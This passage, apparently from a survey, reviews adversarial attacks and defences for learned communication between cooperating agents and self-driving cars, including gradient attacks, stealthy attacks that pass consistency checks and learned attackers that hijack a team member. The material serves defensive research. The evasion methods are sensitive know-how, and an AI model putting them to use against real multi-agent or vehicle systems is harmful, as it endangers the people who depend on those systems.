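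Training through a noisy channel is difficult if nobody knows how the noise behaves, because the training algorithm cannot compute how the received message depends on the sent one. *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) solves this by giving the sender and receiver the same random relabelling of symbols. The sender applies the relabelling to each symbol, and the receiver reverses it. A transmission error is then equally likely to turn a symbol into any of the others, whatever the message was, so the algorithm can compute the gradient.

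The method worked in one of two tasks. In a path-finding task, two agents had to tell each other where their goals were over a channel that flipped 10% of zeros and 5% of ones, so about 27% of the four-bit symbols arrived wrong. The agents learned the task, though more slowly and less well than without noise. They needed fewer than 7 bits per step and had 40, which left plenty of room for repetition. In a search task the flip rates were only 2% and 1%, yet learning was unstable. How well a team copes with noise evidently depends on the task as well as the error rate.

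### Lost messages and temporal message control

Zhang and colleagues measured packet loss between two small computers over a real Wi-Fi network, sending the packets through an access point. Light, medium and heavy background traffic gave loss rates of 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6%. They applied these loss patterns to messages within teams in the combat game StarCraft. Under heavy loss, the win rates of two earlier communication methods, VBC and SchedNet, fell to zero in every scenario tested.

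Training with message loss helped only if the level of loss stayed the same. In one scenario, a team trained with light message loss won 60% of games under light loss and 2% under heavy loss.

Their own design, temporal message control, had no losses in training. It relies on three measures:

- Each receiver keeps the last message from every teammate and reuses it for up to six steps.
- A training penalty discourages senders from changing their messages much from one step to the next, so an old message stays close to the current one.
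- A further training term widens the gap between the receiver's highest and second-highest action values.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why the gap matters. An old message gives three actions the values 2.8, 2.9 and 0.3, so the agent takes the second. The current message would have given 2.9, 2.8 and 0.3. Only two values differ, each by 0.1, but the agent should have taken the first action.

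Temporal message control had the best overall win rates under all three loss patterns. Part of its lead may come from how the methods were compared, because it could reuse old messages while the others received zeros in place of lost ones. Reuse is also limited when many messages in a row are lost. Real losses come in bursts, which make such gaps far more common than they would be if losses were independent. With independent losses, six messages in a row would disappear only about once in 70,000 tries, even at the heavy loss rate. Later designs try to repair lost messages instead of reusing old ones.

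### Messages that remain useful when cut short

In September 2026, Vindbjerg and colleagues trained agents to put the most useful information first. Their method, AH-VIB, generates a message one number at a time, and each number can depend on those before it. During training it also estimates the team's future reward with the full message, $Q_{\text{full}}$, and with only the first $k$ numbers, $Q_k$. The training penalty is the average of

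$$\max(0,\; Q_{\text{full}} - Q_k)$$

over random values of $k$, so agents learn to make short beginnings nearly as valuable as whole messages.

Three simulated robots with narrow fields of view used 32-number messages to coordinate an inspection of several objects. When only a quarter of each message arrived, AH-VIB's average return was −0.2, compared with −6.2 for a similar method that did not order its messages. AH-VIB also had the highest average return when only a tenth arrived, but CommNet did slightly better when at least three quarters arrived.

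Agents sometimes did worse when they received more of a message. Those trained with MADDPG, a standard algorithm that does not order the message's contents, scored an average of −5.4 with a tenth of each message, −13.7 with three quarters and −1.1 with all of it. The exact ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between episodes and came from only three training runs, but an incomplete message may mislead agents more than a nearly empty one.

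The large differences in these returns mostly reflect how well the robots kept apart rather than how much they inspected, because scanning every object earns less than 1 in total, while each pair of robots that come too close loses 0.5 per step. The simulation left out packet loss and delay.

### Does tolerance of noise protect against an attacker?

Tolerance of noise can also protect a team from attack if it comes from a wider margin between actions. In the earlier example, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically changes the score by 0.5, regardless of message length, provided the norm of the weights stays the same. A clean score of 1.55 is enough to keep the action unchanged in 99.9% of draws. An FGSM step of 0.5 per number lowers the score by $0.5\sqrt d$, which is 1.5 for nine numbers, 2 for 16 and 4 for 64. A margin of 1.55 would stop the attack on messages of up to nine numbers, but not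 on longer ones.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Training on random noise barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier against FGSM. The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that performance was more closely related among disturbances of the same type, such as different changes to observations, than between changes to observations and changes to actions. This suggests that a team that handles noisy observations better than other teams will often handle attacked observations better too. It could still lose far more reward to the attack than to the noise, because the correlation doesn't compare the sizes of the two losses.

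The same study found weaker correlations between the effects of disturbing all agents and the effects of disturbing one. A team that tolerates a little noise in every agent may therefore fail when an attacker targets only one.

Standen and colleagues list noise tolerance among the demonstrated benefits of learned communication, then show that small, deliberately chosen changes can harm teams that use it. Their results for RIAL do not show whether training on noise helps, because RIAL's original design, unlike DIAL's, adds no noise to the channel. The experiments with DIAL, the shared relabelling, temporal message control and AH-VIB included no attacker.

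Some of these designs would also affect an attacker. AH-VIB concentrates useful information at the start of a message, so an attacker who can change only a few numbers would know which ones to target. The relabelling used by Freed and colleagues could instead hinder an attacker on the channel. An attacker who does not know the relabelling cannot choose which symbol the receiver will decode, so a deliberate change has the same effect as a random one. A hijacked team member knows the relabelling and can still send any symbol it chooses.

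## Noise and gradient attacks of equal size: vehicles that share what they see

A fair comparison between noise and a gradient attack requires the same limit on how far each may change a message. James Tu and colleagues applied such a limit in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021). Their task is object detection rather than reinforcement learning, so the agents take no actions and earn no reward. The experiment is still relevant to cooperating reinforcement-learning agents because its messages are also learned vectors. The results show how far a small change to a learned message can distort the receiver's output, but not how much that distortion would reduce a team's reward over an episode.

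### Feature maps and a limit of 0.1

The agents are self-driving cars that scan their surroundings with lasers. The first half of a detection network converts each scan into a feature map, a grid over the ground with a list of numbers for every cell. The cars broadcast these maps. A receiving car rotates and shifts the maps into its own coordinates, combines them with its own map using a design called V2VNet, and uses the second half of the network to draw boxes around the vehicles it detects.

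Feature maps are far longer than the messages in most reinforcement-learning experiments. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a method for spotting malicious senders, uses maps of 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers per cell, or 262,144 numbers per map. Cars could also share finished bounding boxes, but *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) notes that an attacker can then trivially insert or alter a box.

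In the 2021 experiment, the attacker controls one car and can change each number in its feature map by at most 0.1. The experiment compares this attack with uniform noise, drawn for each number between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise rarely reaches the limit, so its total length is about 58% of that of a change that uses the full 0.1 everywhere. This difference matters much less than the noise's lack of direction. For a linear receiver that weighs 262,144 numbers equally, a random change has about 1/512 of the effect of the worst change of the same length.

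The attack itself is PGD. Its loss $L$ falls as the victim becomes less confident about objects it had detected and more confident about objects in empty places. The attacker compares the victim's output with its output on the clean message, so it does not need to know where the real vehicles are. New scans arrive ten times a second, which leaves time for only one gradient step per scan. The attacker therefore starts from the change $\delta_t$ that it used on the previous scan:

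$$\delta_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(H(\delta_t) - \alpha \nabla L,\; -0.1,\; 0.1\big)$$

Here $H$ shifts and rotates the old change to allow for the car's own movement, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

### Noise had no effect, and PGD nearly blinded a pair of cars

Tu and colleagues measured average precision, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of real vehicles found. A perfect detector scores 100, and a box counts as right if its overlap with the true box exceeds 70% of the area the two cover together. Uniform noise had no effect on this score. The gradient attacks did:

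| Cars, including the attacker | No attack | New FGSM step on each scan | PGD, reusing the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 56.98 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 89.93 | 80.21 | 52.31 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 87.05 | 76.18 |

Both gradient attacks take one step per scan under the same limit, so the large gap between them comes from carrying the change over from one scan to the next. Allowing for the car's movement made little difference, as precision with two cars was 7.17 without it and slightly higher with it.

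The choice of loss also mattered. When the attacker maximised the detector's ordinary training loss, precision with two cars fell only to 20.8. A gradient attack can therefore do little damage because its objective is poor, even when the attacked model is not robust.

### Honest messages dilute the attack

If a receiver averages $n$ feature maps, a change of $\delta$ in one map moves the average by $\delta/n$. The attacker's influence therefore falls from a half with two cars to a sixth with six. Honest cars also add their own views, so precision without an attack rises too. The attack lowered precision by 75 points with two cars, 38 with four and 17 with six.

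Averaging alone gives limited protection, however. Tu and colleagues replaced V2VNet's learned combination step with a plain average, and then tried medians inside V2VNet:

| How the receiver combines maps | 4 cars, no attack | 2 cars, attacked | 4 cars, attacked | 6 cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.25 | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| V2VNet with averages | 89.93 | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
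| V2VNet with medians | 87.12 | 12.8 | 67.70 | 86.30 |
| V2VNet with soft medians | 89.67 | 21.53 | 61.37 | 84.99 |

Most small changes to one input leave a median unchanged. Suppose five cars send 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same place on the map. An attacker who lowers the 0.9 to 0.8 moves the average by 0.02 and leaves the median at 0.4. But if the attacker controls the car that sent 0.4, lowering that value to 0.3 moves the median by 0.1. Medians also discard information from honest cars, which lowered the score by 2.8 points with four cars and no attack. The soft median, a smoothed version, lowered it by only 0.3 points.

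Several attackers can overcome the dilution, especially if they compute their changes jointly. With four cars, two attackers cut precision to 39.02 when working separately and to 28.31 when working together. Three attackers cut it to 24.27 separately and 12.07 together.

When half of the cars attacked together, larger groups had higher precision. Precision was 7.55 in a group of two, 28.31 in a group of four and 35.13 in a group of six, so the share of attackers does not determine the damage by itself.

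Dilution also depends on the receiver not favouring the attacker's message. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, study Where2comm, in which cars send only the parts of the map that seem most informative and receivers weight them by attention. They argue that a malicious feature that looks informative is more likely to be sent and can then receive a large weight. The same concern applies to TarMAC's signatures.

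### Attacking without the victim's network

When Tu and colleagues computed the change on a substitute network, precision with two cars fell only from 82.19 to 81.31, even though the substitute had the same architecture and training data as the network they attacked.

This happens because training doesn't fix which number in a feature map stands for what. Two networks that detect objects equally well can, for example, store the same information in a different order. A change designed for the substitute's features therefore points in a nearly arbitrary direction in the victim's and behaves much like noise. Attacks on images avoid this problem because every network receives the same pixels. Agents should have similar protection if they learn their own messages, but not if they share raw observations.

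An attacker who can intercept messages can remove much of that protection. Tu and colleagues trained the substitute's encoder $F'$ and detector $G'$ together with a discriminator $D$, a network that tries to tell the victim's real messages $F(x)$ from the substitute's:

$$\min_{F',\,G'}\; \max_D\; \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta\big[\log D(F(x)) + \log(1 - D(F'(x)))\big]$$

The first term keeps the substitute good at detection. The second rewards it for producing messages that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker needs samples of the messages but not the laser scans used to produce them.

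With features aligned in this way, the attack lowered precision to 72.45, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 75 points for the attacker with full access. An extra technique for improving transfer lowered precision only slightly further, to 71.76. The aligned attack did better in a second task, where drones with cameras detect objects on a table, cutting precision from 66.28 to 42.59. A later section covers other ways to attack robot teams without access to their networks.

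### Adversarial training and its dependence on the threat

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each training example, an inner search finds a harmful change within the limit, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to perform well despite it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{task}\big(G(m_1, \dots, m_i + \delta, \dots, m_N);\theta\big)\Big]$$

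The notation $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no number in the message may move by more than $\varepsilon$. In practice, PGD stands in for the exact maximum. Tu and colleagues trained groups of four cars against different numbers of cooperating attackers:

| Attackers in training | No attackers | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
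| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

Training against one attacker removed almost all the damage from one attacker and did not reduce performance on clean messages. A 15-point gap remained against three attackers, so designers need to train against at least as many attackers as they expect.

These tests used the same type of attack and the same limit in training and testing. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used a different type of attack in testing. A detector trained on PGD scored 75.6 under PGD but 43.2 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method. A car using only its own sensors scored 64.1, so under the Carlini–Wagner attack the trained detector would have scored higher without its teammates' messages. The drop may overstate the effect of switching methods, because the Carlini–Wagner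 attack ran for 30 steps and PGD for 15. The test also used only one scene of 100 frames. Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents show that adversarial training can also fail if attackers may change messages without limit.

Li and colleagues proposed a consensus check that does not depend on the type of attack. The car compares what it detects alone with what it detects using a random group of teammates. If the results differ too much, it draws another group. With one attacker among five teammates, a random group of three is free of attackers 40% of the time, and the check needed 2.3 draws on average. It scored 77.9 under PGD and 74.5 under Carlini–Wagner. *Robust Collaborative Perception* (Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training with a consensus mechanism.

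### Larger limits make some noise harmful

The 2021 finding that noise has no effect does not hold for every system. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested noise and gradient attacks under the same size limit on six systems. Five translate features between cars with different sensors or networks, and the sixth, V2VAM, serves identical cars. Both noise and attacks could change each number in a message by up to the size of the receiver's own number at the same position or the average size of the receiver's numbers, whichever was larger.

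The scores below count a box as right at 50% overlap, so they are not comparable with those of 2021.

| System | No attack | Uniform noise | PGD, same step everywhere | Strongest PGD | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 86.6 | 74.4 | 82.2 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| STAMP | 89.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| CodeFilling | 87.6 | 87.3 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | 88.0 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 76.8 |
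| UniTrans | 88.2 | 86.6 | 29.9 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| V2VAM | 95.7 | 94.6 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Noise had little effect on four of the systems but lowered HEAL's score by 12 points and STAMP's by 18. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit by 50%, noise reduced HEAL's score to 40.0 and STAMP's to 34.2, while V2VAM still scored 92.9.

On HEAL and STAMP, noise even did more damage than a common form of PGD, which took 50 steps and used the average limit to set one step size for every number. Most of the map is empty ground, where the numbers and hence the limits are small, so the average limit and the step size were small too. But the gradient was non-zero for fewer than 1% of the numbers, all at places with large limits. PGD therefore stopped far short of the permitted change, while noise spread across the whole range. With steps fitted to each number's own limit, 50-step PGD cut HEAL's score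 to 37.3.

The strongest PGD, with 500 gradient computations per scan, was less effective than the generator on three systems. The generator is a network trained in advance to output a harmful change in one pass. Unlike a learned attack in the reinforcement-learning sense, it targets only the current scan. It changes whole neighbourhoods of cells, whereas PGD has no gradient to follow in the cells around an object, and those cells can still produce a detection. The generator took 2 milliseconds on a vehicle computer, while the strongest PGD took at least 2.3 seconds, far longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans.

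Generators also transferred much better than the substitute networks of 2021. One trained on STAMP cut HEAL's score to 20.4, almost the same result as HEAL's own generator achieved. None transferred well to CodeFilling, which converts features into discrete codes, and the best left its score at 84.7.

A corrupted message can do much more harm than a missing one. In recordings of real traffic, deleting the attacker's message changed precision by at most 1.1 points, but replacing it with the generator's version cut HEAL's score from 74.4 to 29.0.

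### Damage and detection

A damaging attack is less of a threat if the receiver can recognise it. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 2021 attack on V2VNet in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, with a limit of 0.5 on the change to each number. Precision fell from 85 to 23 at 70% overlap, but only from 91 to 74 at 50% overlap, so badly placed boxes accounted for much of the harm. Ordinary PGD cut precision at 50% overlap to 31. Two consistency checks, one of them Li and colleagues' consensus check, rejected both attacks every time and restored that precision to 88 or 89. An attack with a limit of 0.1 might have been harder to detect, but the comparison did not include one.

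Lin and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps the message consistent with what the victim can see and concentrates its changes where the victim's sensors provide little evidence. It cut the score to 53, which was less damage than PGD did, but it passed both checks every time. A version computed on five other networks, without using the victim's own, cut the score to 65 and passed at least 99.8% of the time. This weakness is hard to remove because messages are most useful where the receiver cannot see for itself. Agents searching a grid have the same difficulty with reports about cells they have not visited.

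Lin and colleagues' own defence checks senders over time. On the same dataset, it rejected at least 95% of these attacks but accepted only about 70% of honest messages.

Defences that trust a car more when its features resemble those of the other cars have a different weakness. He et al. point out that several attackers with similar malicious features can make one another seem trustworthy and form a false consensus, even if each computes its change independently.

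## Four attacks tested on the same teams

In December 2023, Yu and colleagues tested Gaussian noise, the Monte-Carlo attack, FGSM and PGD on the same teams of reinforcement-learning agents, mainly to evaluate a defence called ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication). Unlike the vehicle detectors, these agents act on the messages they receive, so the experiment measures how much corrupted messages delay a whole task.

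### Three tasks for five agents

All three tasks have five agents, and an episode ends when every agent has finished or time runs out.

- **Food Collector** takes place in a square field with sides of length 1. Each agent looks for its own food, sees to a distance of 0.2 and moves 0.15 per step. Agents broadcast the coordinates of any teammate's food they find, under a fixed rule.
- **Predator Prey** is the search on a ten-by-ten grid described earlier, with learned messages.
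- **Treasure Hunt** gives each agent the coordinates of its own treasure, which the others cannot see. The agent cannot collect this treasure itself, so it has to learn to tell its teammates where to go.

Yu and colleagues compared TarMAC, the undefended baseline, with three defences: adversarial training, ADMAC, and a message ensemble from Sun and colleagues that follows the consensus of the incoming messages. They trained five models of each design from different random seeds, ran 500 test episodes per setting, and recorded the average number of steps to completion.

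The attack probability for each message ranged from 0 to 0.3. At 0.3, an agent with four incoming messages receives at least one altered message on 76% of steps. All four attacks used the same probabilities, so they changed the same number of messages on average. They differed in how much they changed each message and in what the attacker knew.

### Noise did the least damage

Yu and colleagues found that Gaussian noise was the weakest of the four attacks. The top of each of their plots roughly marks the slowest average time of any design at any attack probability. Without an attack, the fastest design took about 16 steps in Food Collector, 12 in Predator Prey and 16 in Treasure Hunt.

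| Top of the plot, in steps (approximate) | Gaussian noise | Monte-Carlo | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | 24 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| Predator Prey | 20 | 26 | 30 | 22 |
| Treasure Hunt | 24 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

The noise column may overstate the harm from noise, because the message-ensemble defence was slow even without an attack and its curve may be the highest in those plots. The other columns are too coarse to rank the three stronger attacks for any particular design. FGSM's plots reach the highest values in every task, but the slowest design may differ between plots. Yu and colleagues do not rank these attacks.

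The harm also depended on the task. Yu and colleagues used TarMAC's slowdown under noise to rank the tasks by how much they rely on communication, with Treasure Hunt first, Food Collector second and Predator Prey third. Treasure Hunt's rank makes sense because its agents cannot see the treasures they must collect, whereas a predator can still find the prey by searching alone. Under FGSM, the top of the Treasure Hunt plot is about 39 steps above the fastest unattacked time, compared with 18 or 19 in the other two tasks.

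Noise is an imperfect gauge of a task's need for communication, because its effect also depends on how a message encodes its content. Suppose that Food Collector's coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the field. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 then shifts the reported position by about 0.25 in each direction, which is farther than an agent can see. An agent that went to the reported spot would have the food in view only

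$$1 - e^{-0.2^2/(2 \times 0.25^2)} \approx 27\%$$

of the time. A learned message could spread the same information over many numbers and lose much less of it. Cutting off all messages, as Singh and colleagues did, is a more direct test of how much a team needs them.

### The attacks had unequal budgets

The table compares how far each attack moves the numbers in a message, which normally lie between −1 and 1. The calculations assume that clean values are spread evenly over that range and that the harmful direction is independent of their sign. They use the attack formulas as written, without clipping the results.

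| Attack | Setting | Typical change per number | Numbers pushed outside the valid range | Needs the victim's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | No |
| Monte-Carlo | Worst of ten random valid messages | About 0.8 | None | Yes, to score candidates |
| FGSM | One step of 1 | 1 | 50% | Yes, for gradients |
| PGD | Five steps of 0.3 | Up to 1.5 | Up to 75% | Yes, for gradients |

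The weakest attack made the smallest changes and used the least knowledge, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the direction of the changes and how much from their size.

In the earlier example of a weighted-sum receiver, noise added to a 16-number message flips the action 2.3% of the time. Doubling the noise, so that its typical length matches that of FGSM's change, raises this to 16%. FGSM flips the action every time, so the gap comes partly from length but mostly from direction.

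The size of the perturbation matters more when a message has only two numbers. If both numbers count equally and the clean score is again 1, an FGSM step of 1 lowers the score by 1.41 and flips the action. A step of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.71 and never flips the action, whereas noise of that size occasionally does. Yu and colleagues do not give the length of their messages. In the original Food Collector task, Sun and colleagues used messages of eight numbers, which gave the sender's location and readings from six sensors. With eight equally weighted numbers, a step of 0.5 would flip the action.

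One argument for leaving the budgets unequal is that Yu and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change, so each attack should use whatever setting works best for it. A standard deviation of 0.5 is unlikely to be the best setting for noise. But in the weighted-sum example, even very large noise can flip the action at most half the time, because it is as likely to push the score up as down.

The Monte-Carlo attack also discards the original message, and in the example with 16 numbers, a single random replacement was far more harmful than noise. Much of the attack's advantage over noise could therefore come from replacing the message rather than from choosing the worst of ten candidates. Yu and colleagues used random replacements to train ADMAC but did not include them among the four test attacks.

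It is also puzzling that PGD's plots do not reach as high as FGSM's, since PGD could move each number farther and recomputing the gradient usually helps. PGD's steps may partly cancel. If the gradient changes sign along the way, five steps of 0.3 can leave a number only 0.3 or 0.9 from its starting point. Another possible explanation is that both attacks target only the next action, so the more effective one need not cause the longer delay. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity (2026)*, one team also did worse under FGSM than under five-step PGD at nominal sizes of 0.3 and 0.5.

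### Later experiments with matched limits

Later studies control better for the size of the perturbation, although two of them attack observations rather than messages. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests noise that randomly changes every number by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and limits its white-box gradient attack to the same $\varepsilon$. The equivalent control for FGSM in Yu and colleagues' experiment would be to add 1 or −1 at random to every number.

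*RoAd-RL (2026)*, a simulated-driving benchmark, runs FGSM and PGD at the same attack sizes, from 0 to 0.05. It then measures the area under the curve of reward against attack size, so the ranking does not depend on one size.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, came closer to a matched comparison of attacks on messages. Their agents play StarCraft and send messages of 33 discrete symbols, 32 for the sender's state and one for its last action. A random attack changes 10, 20 or 30 symbols to other valid ones. A gradient attack can change up to the same number, but uses the replacements predicted to alter the receiver's action most.

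The gradient attack did more damage. Changing only ten symbols reduced the win rate significantly, even at the lowest attack rate, where a link delivered an altered message 10% of the time. Both attacks worked under the same limit, so the limit cannot explain the difference, but the gradient attacker had far more information, including the internal state of the receiver's message-tracking module.

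Randomly changing ten of a message's 33 symbols sometimes raised the win rate above its unattacked level of 52.5%. The simulated channel lost 90% of honest messages but always delivered the attacker's, so a message with 23 correct symbols could be more useful than none. A third attack, which resent genuine messages from 10 to 30 steps earlier, did the least harm, but its budget is the age of the message, which cannot be compared with a number of changed symbols. All these results come from one scenario with six agents.

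### How ADMAC weighs a message

Under ADMAC, an agent scores each action separately for each message and gives less weight to messages that look unreliable. Yu and colleagues call this active defence, in contrast to designs that take in all messages equally and try to make a safe decision anyway. At each time step, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It updates its memory $h_i$ with its latest observation $o_i$.
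2. From this memory, it computes a base score $b(h_i)$ for every action.
3. For each incoming message $m_j$, it computes another set of scores, $r(o_i, m_j)$, which express what the message recommends.
4. A separate network, the reliability estimator, reads the memory, the observation and the message, and produces a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1.
5. The agent adds everything up and converts the totals into probabilities:

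$$v_i = b(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, r(o_i, m_j), \qquad P(a_k) = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_{l} e^{v_i[l]}}$$

Suppose an agent's base scores for going north, going east and staying put are 1, 0.5 and 0. A false message recommends going east, with scores of −1, 2 and 0. At full weight, the totals are 0, 2.5 and 0, and the agent goes east with 86% probability. At a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.9, 0.7 and 0, and that probability falls to 37%, close to the 31% without the message.

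Yu and colleagues proved that raising a message's weight always raises the probability of the action it recommends most and lowers that of the action it recommends least. Common designs pass all messages through a nonlinear network together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one message.

However, a message with a low weight can still have a large effect, because the formula puts no limit on the scores $r$ and the attacker may send numbers far outside the usual range. If a message produced a score of 20 for going east, it would still add 2 to the total at a weight of 0.1.

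### Training the reliability estimator

Yu and colleagues first trained the agents with clean messages. They then collected about 300,000 examples for the estimator, altering some messages and leaving others unchanged. Some of the altered messages were random replacements, and the rest came from a one-step gradient attack with a fixed length. The agents computed actions in response to the altered messages but did not carry out those actions.

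The training labels depend on whether a message is helpful, not on whether it is genuine. Let $k^*$ be the action the agent would most probably take if nobody had altered any messages. A message counts as reliable if it gives $k^*$ a better score than it gives the average of all $K$ actions:

$$r(o_i, m_j)[k^*] > \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r(o_i, m_j)[k]$$

In the example, the false message has an average score of 0.33. It counts as unreliable if the best action is north, which has a score of −1 in the message, but as reliable if the best action is east, even though an attacker wrote it. A genuine message can also count as unreliable. The rule assumes that the agents' original policy is good, since otherwise the estimator learns to favour messages that support the policy's mistakes.

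ADMAC performed best overall. Yu and colleagues stress that the estimator had no prior information about the four test attacks, but those attacks partly resembled the ones used in training. The gradient attack in training used the same objective as FGSM and PGD in the main tests. If the Monte-Carlo attack drew its candidates from the whole valid range, they came from the same distribution as the random replacements.

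The test conditions also put the message-ensemble defence at a disadvantage, because it relies on a majority of messages being honest. With four incoming messages and an attack probability of 0.3, an agent lacks that majority on about 35% of steps. Adversarial training held up better than TarMAC under strong attacks, but agents trained this way finished slightly more slowly when there was no attack.

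### What the estimator contributes, and where it struggles

To see which part of ADMAC helps, Yu and colleagues compared TarMAC with three versions of ADMAC at an attack probability of 0.3: the scoring system alone, the full system with its estimator, and the scoring system with an ideal estimator that never misclassifies a message. The scoring system alone sometimes made the team slightly more robust. Adding the estimator helped considerably, especially against the three attacks that use the victim's network, and the ideal estimator did best.

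In Predator Prey, ADMAC was faster than TarMAC even without an attack, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the scoring system. Part of its lead under attack in that task may therefore not come from detecting bad messages.

The estimator was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, the task where messages matter most. Its recall (the share of cases it found) and precision (the share of its findings that were right) were 0.90 and 0.86 in Food Collector, 0.87 and 0.84 in Predator Prey, and 0.79 and 0.76 in Treasure Hunt. In Treasure Hunt, only one agent knows where a given treasure is, so the others have little to check its message against. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when a message is likely to carry unique information.

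In 2026, Hu and colleagues built Herald, a module that predicts each teammate's next message from earlier ones. It compares the prediction with the message that arrives and computes a trust score based on the difference, the prediction's uncertainty and the other messages received at the same step. If the score is below a threshold, Herald replaces the message with a prediction, whereas ADMAC only reduces a suspicious message's weight.

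The check restored performance under all three of Hu and colleagues' attacks, including at higher attack rates than in training. But they trained a separate version for each attack, and these results do not show how a version trained on one attack would handle another. Prediction also cannot confirm a new event, such as a teammate's first sighting of a target.

### A filter that compares messages with each other

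Weighting messages by their credibility predates ADMAC. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter based on the fact that nearby agents should see related things. The filter uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to describe how strongly two agents' messages should agree given their relative positions.

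The receiver considers three possibilities for each sender: the sender is telling the truth, telling a plausible lie that fits some other place, or telling an implausible lie. It calculates how well each combination of these possibilities explains all the messages it has received, then weights each sender by the resulting probability that the sender is truthful. In ADMAC, the receiver instead checks each message against its own observation and memory, so it does not need to know where its teammates are or assume that they see overlapping areas.

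Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter with senders that had different amounts of knowledge. In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. One of the six could be dishonest.

| Dishonest sender | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no goal | 74.2% | 74.6% |
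| Trained without knowing about any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Trained to keep its messages within the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained against this filter | – | 63.5% |

Without the filter, the faulty sender did little harm, but a trained sender reduced the group to guessing. The filter prevented most of this damage unless the sender knew how the filter worked.

The filter also has to be set for a realistic maximum number of dishonest agents. In a group of eight agents, two of them dishonest, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter was set for one and 74.8% when it was set for two.

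In a second test, six reinforcement-learning agents had to cover a grid as quickly as possible, but one of them tried to cover as much as it could by itself. After 58 steps, a fully cooperative team had covered about 70% of the free area. With a manipulative sender and no filter, the team covered 44.5%, no more than agents that did not communicate. With the filter, the team covered 64.9%, or 56.5% if the sender had been trained with knowledge of the filter.

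Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably catch every dishonest sender without harming honest teams, because a capable sender can make its messages arbitrarily similar to genuine ones. They therefore propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it. Yu and colleagues' four attacks do not test ADMAC this way, because none is explicitly designed to get a high reliability weight.

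## Attackers that learn what to say over a whole episode

A learned attacker plans for the whole episode, so it may send a message that has no immediate effect but harms the team many steps later.

In the grid search, a predator loses 0.05 for every step until it reaches the prey. Suppose one predator is walking north and will turn east at the top of the grid, where the prey is. If a false message makes it step south and the next honest message corrects the mistake, the predator loses two steps, or 0.1. If the attacker instead sends a false report that a teammate has already searched the eastern half, the predator still goes north, but it turns west at the top and loses 20 steps, or 1.0. A gradient attack would assign this message no value because the next action stays the same, and it would need ten successful one-step diversions to do equal damage.

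Planning matters less if the attacker can change messages at every step, because small diversions also add up. But they may partly cancel out, since an attack that only lowers the best action's probability can push the predator south at one step and back north at the next.

### Training an attacker on the team's losses

To train such an attacker, researchers freeze the team's networks and treat the team as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the message it sends, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward. It therefore looks for the policy $\xi$ that maximises

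$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

This requires no gradients through the victim's network, but the attacker has to play many episodes with the team.

In their experiments, first released in 2021, Xue and colleagues trained a small network to control one hijacked agent's messages. The network reads the agent's history, its incoming messages and the honest message $m$ it was about to send. It outputs the centre of a normal distribution, from which the attacker draws a change $\delta$. In the simplest version the agent then sends $\hat m = m + \delta$. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, with a penalty on the size of the change:

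$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-c, 1+c)\,A)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - \hat m)^2\big]$$

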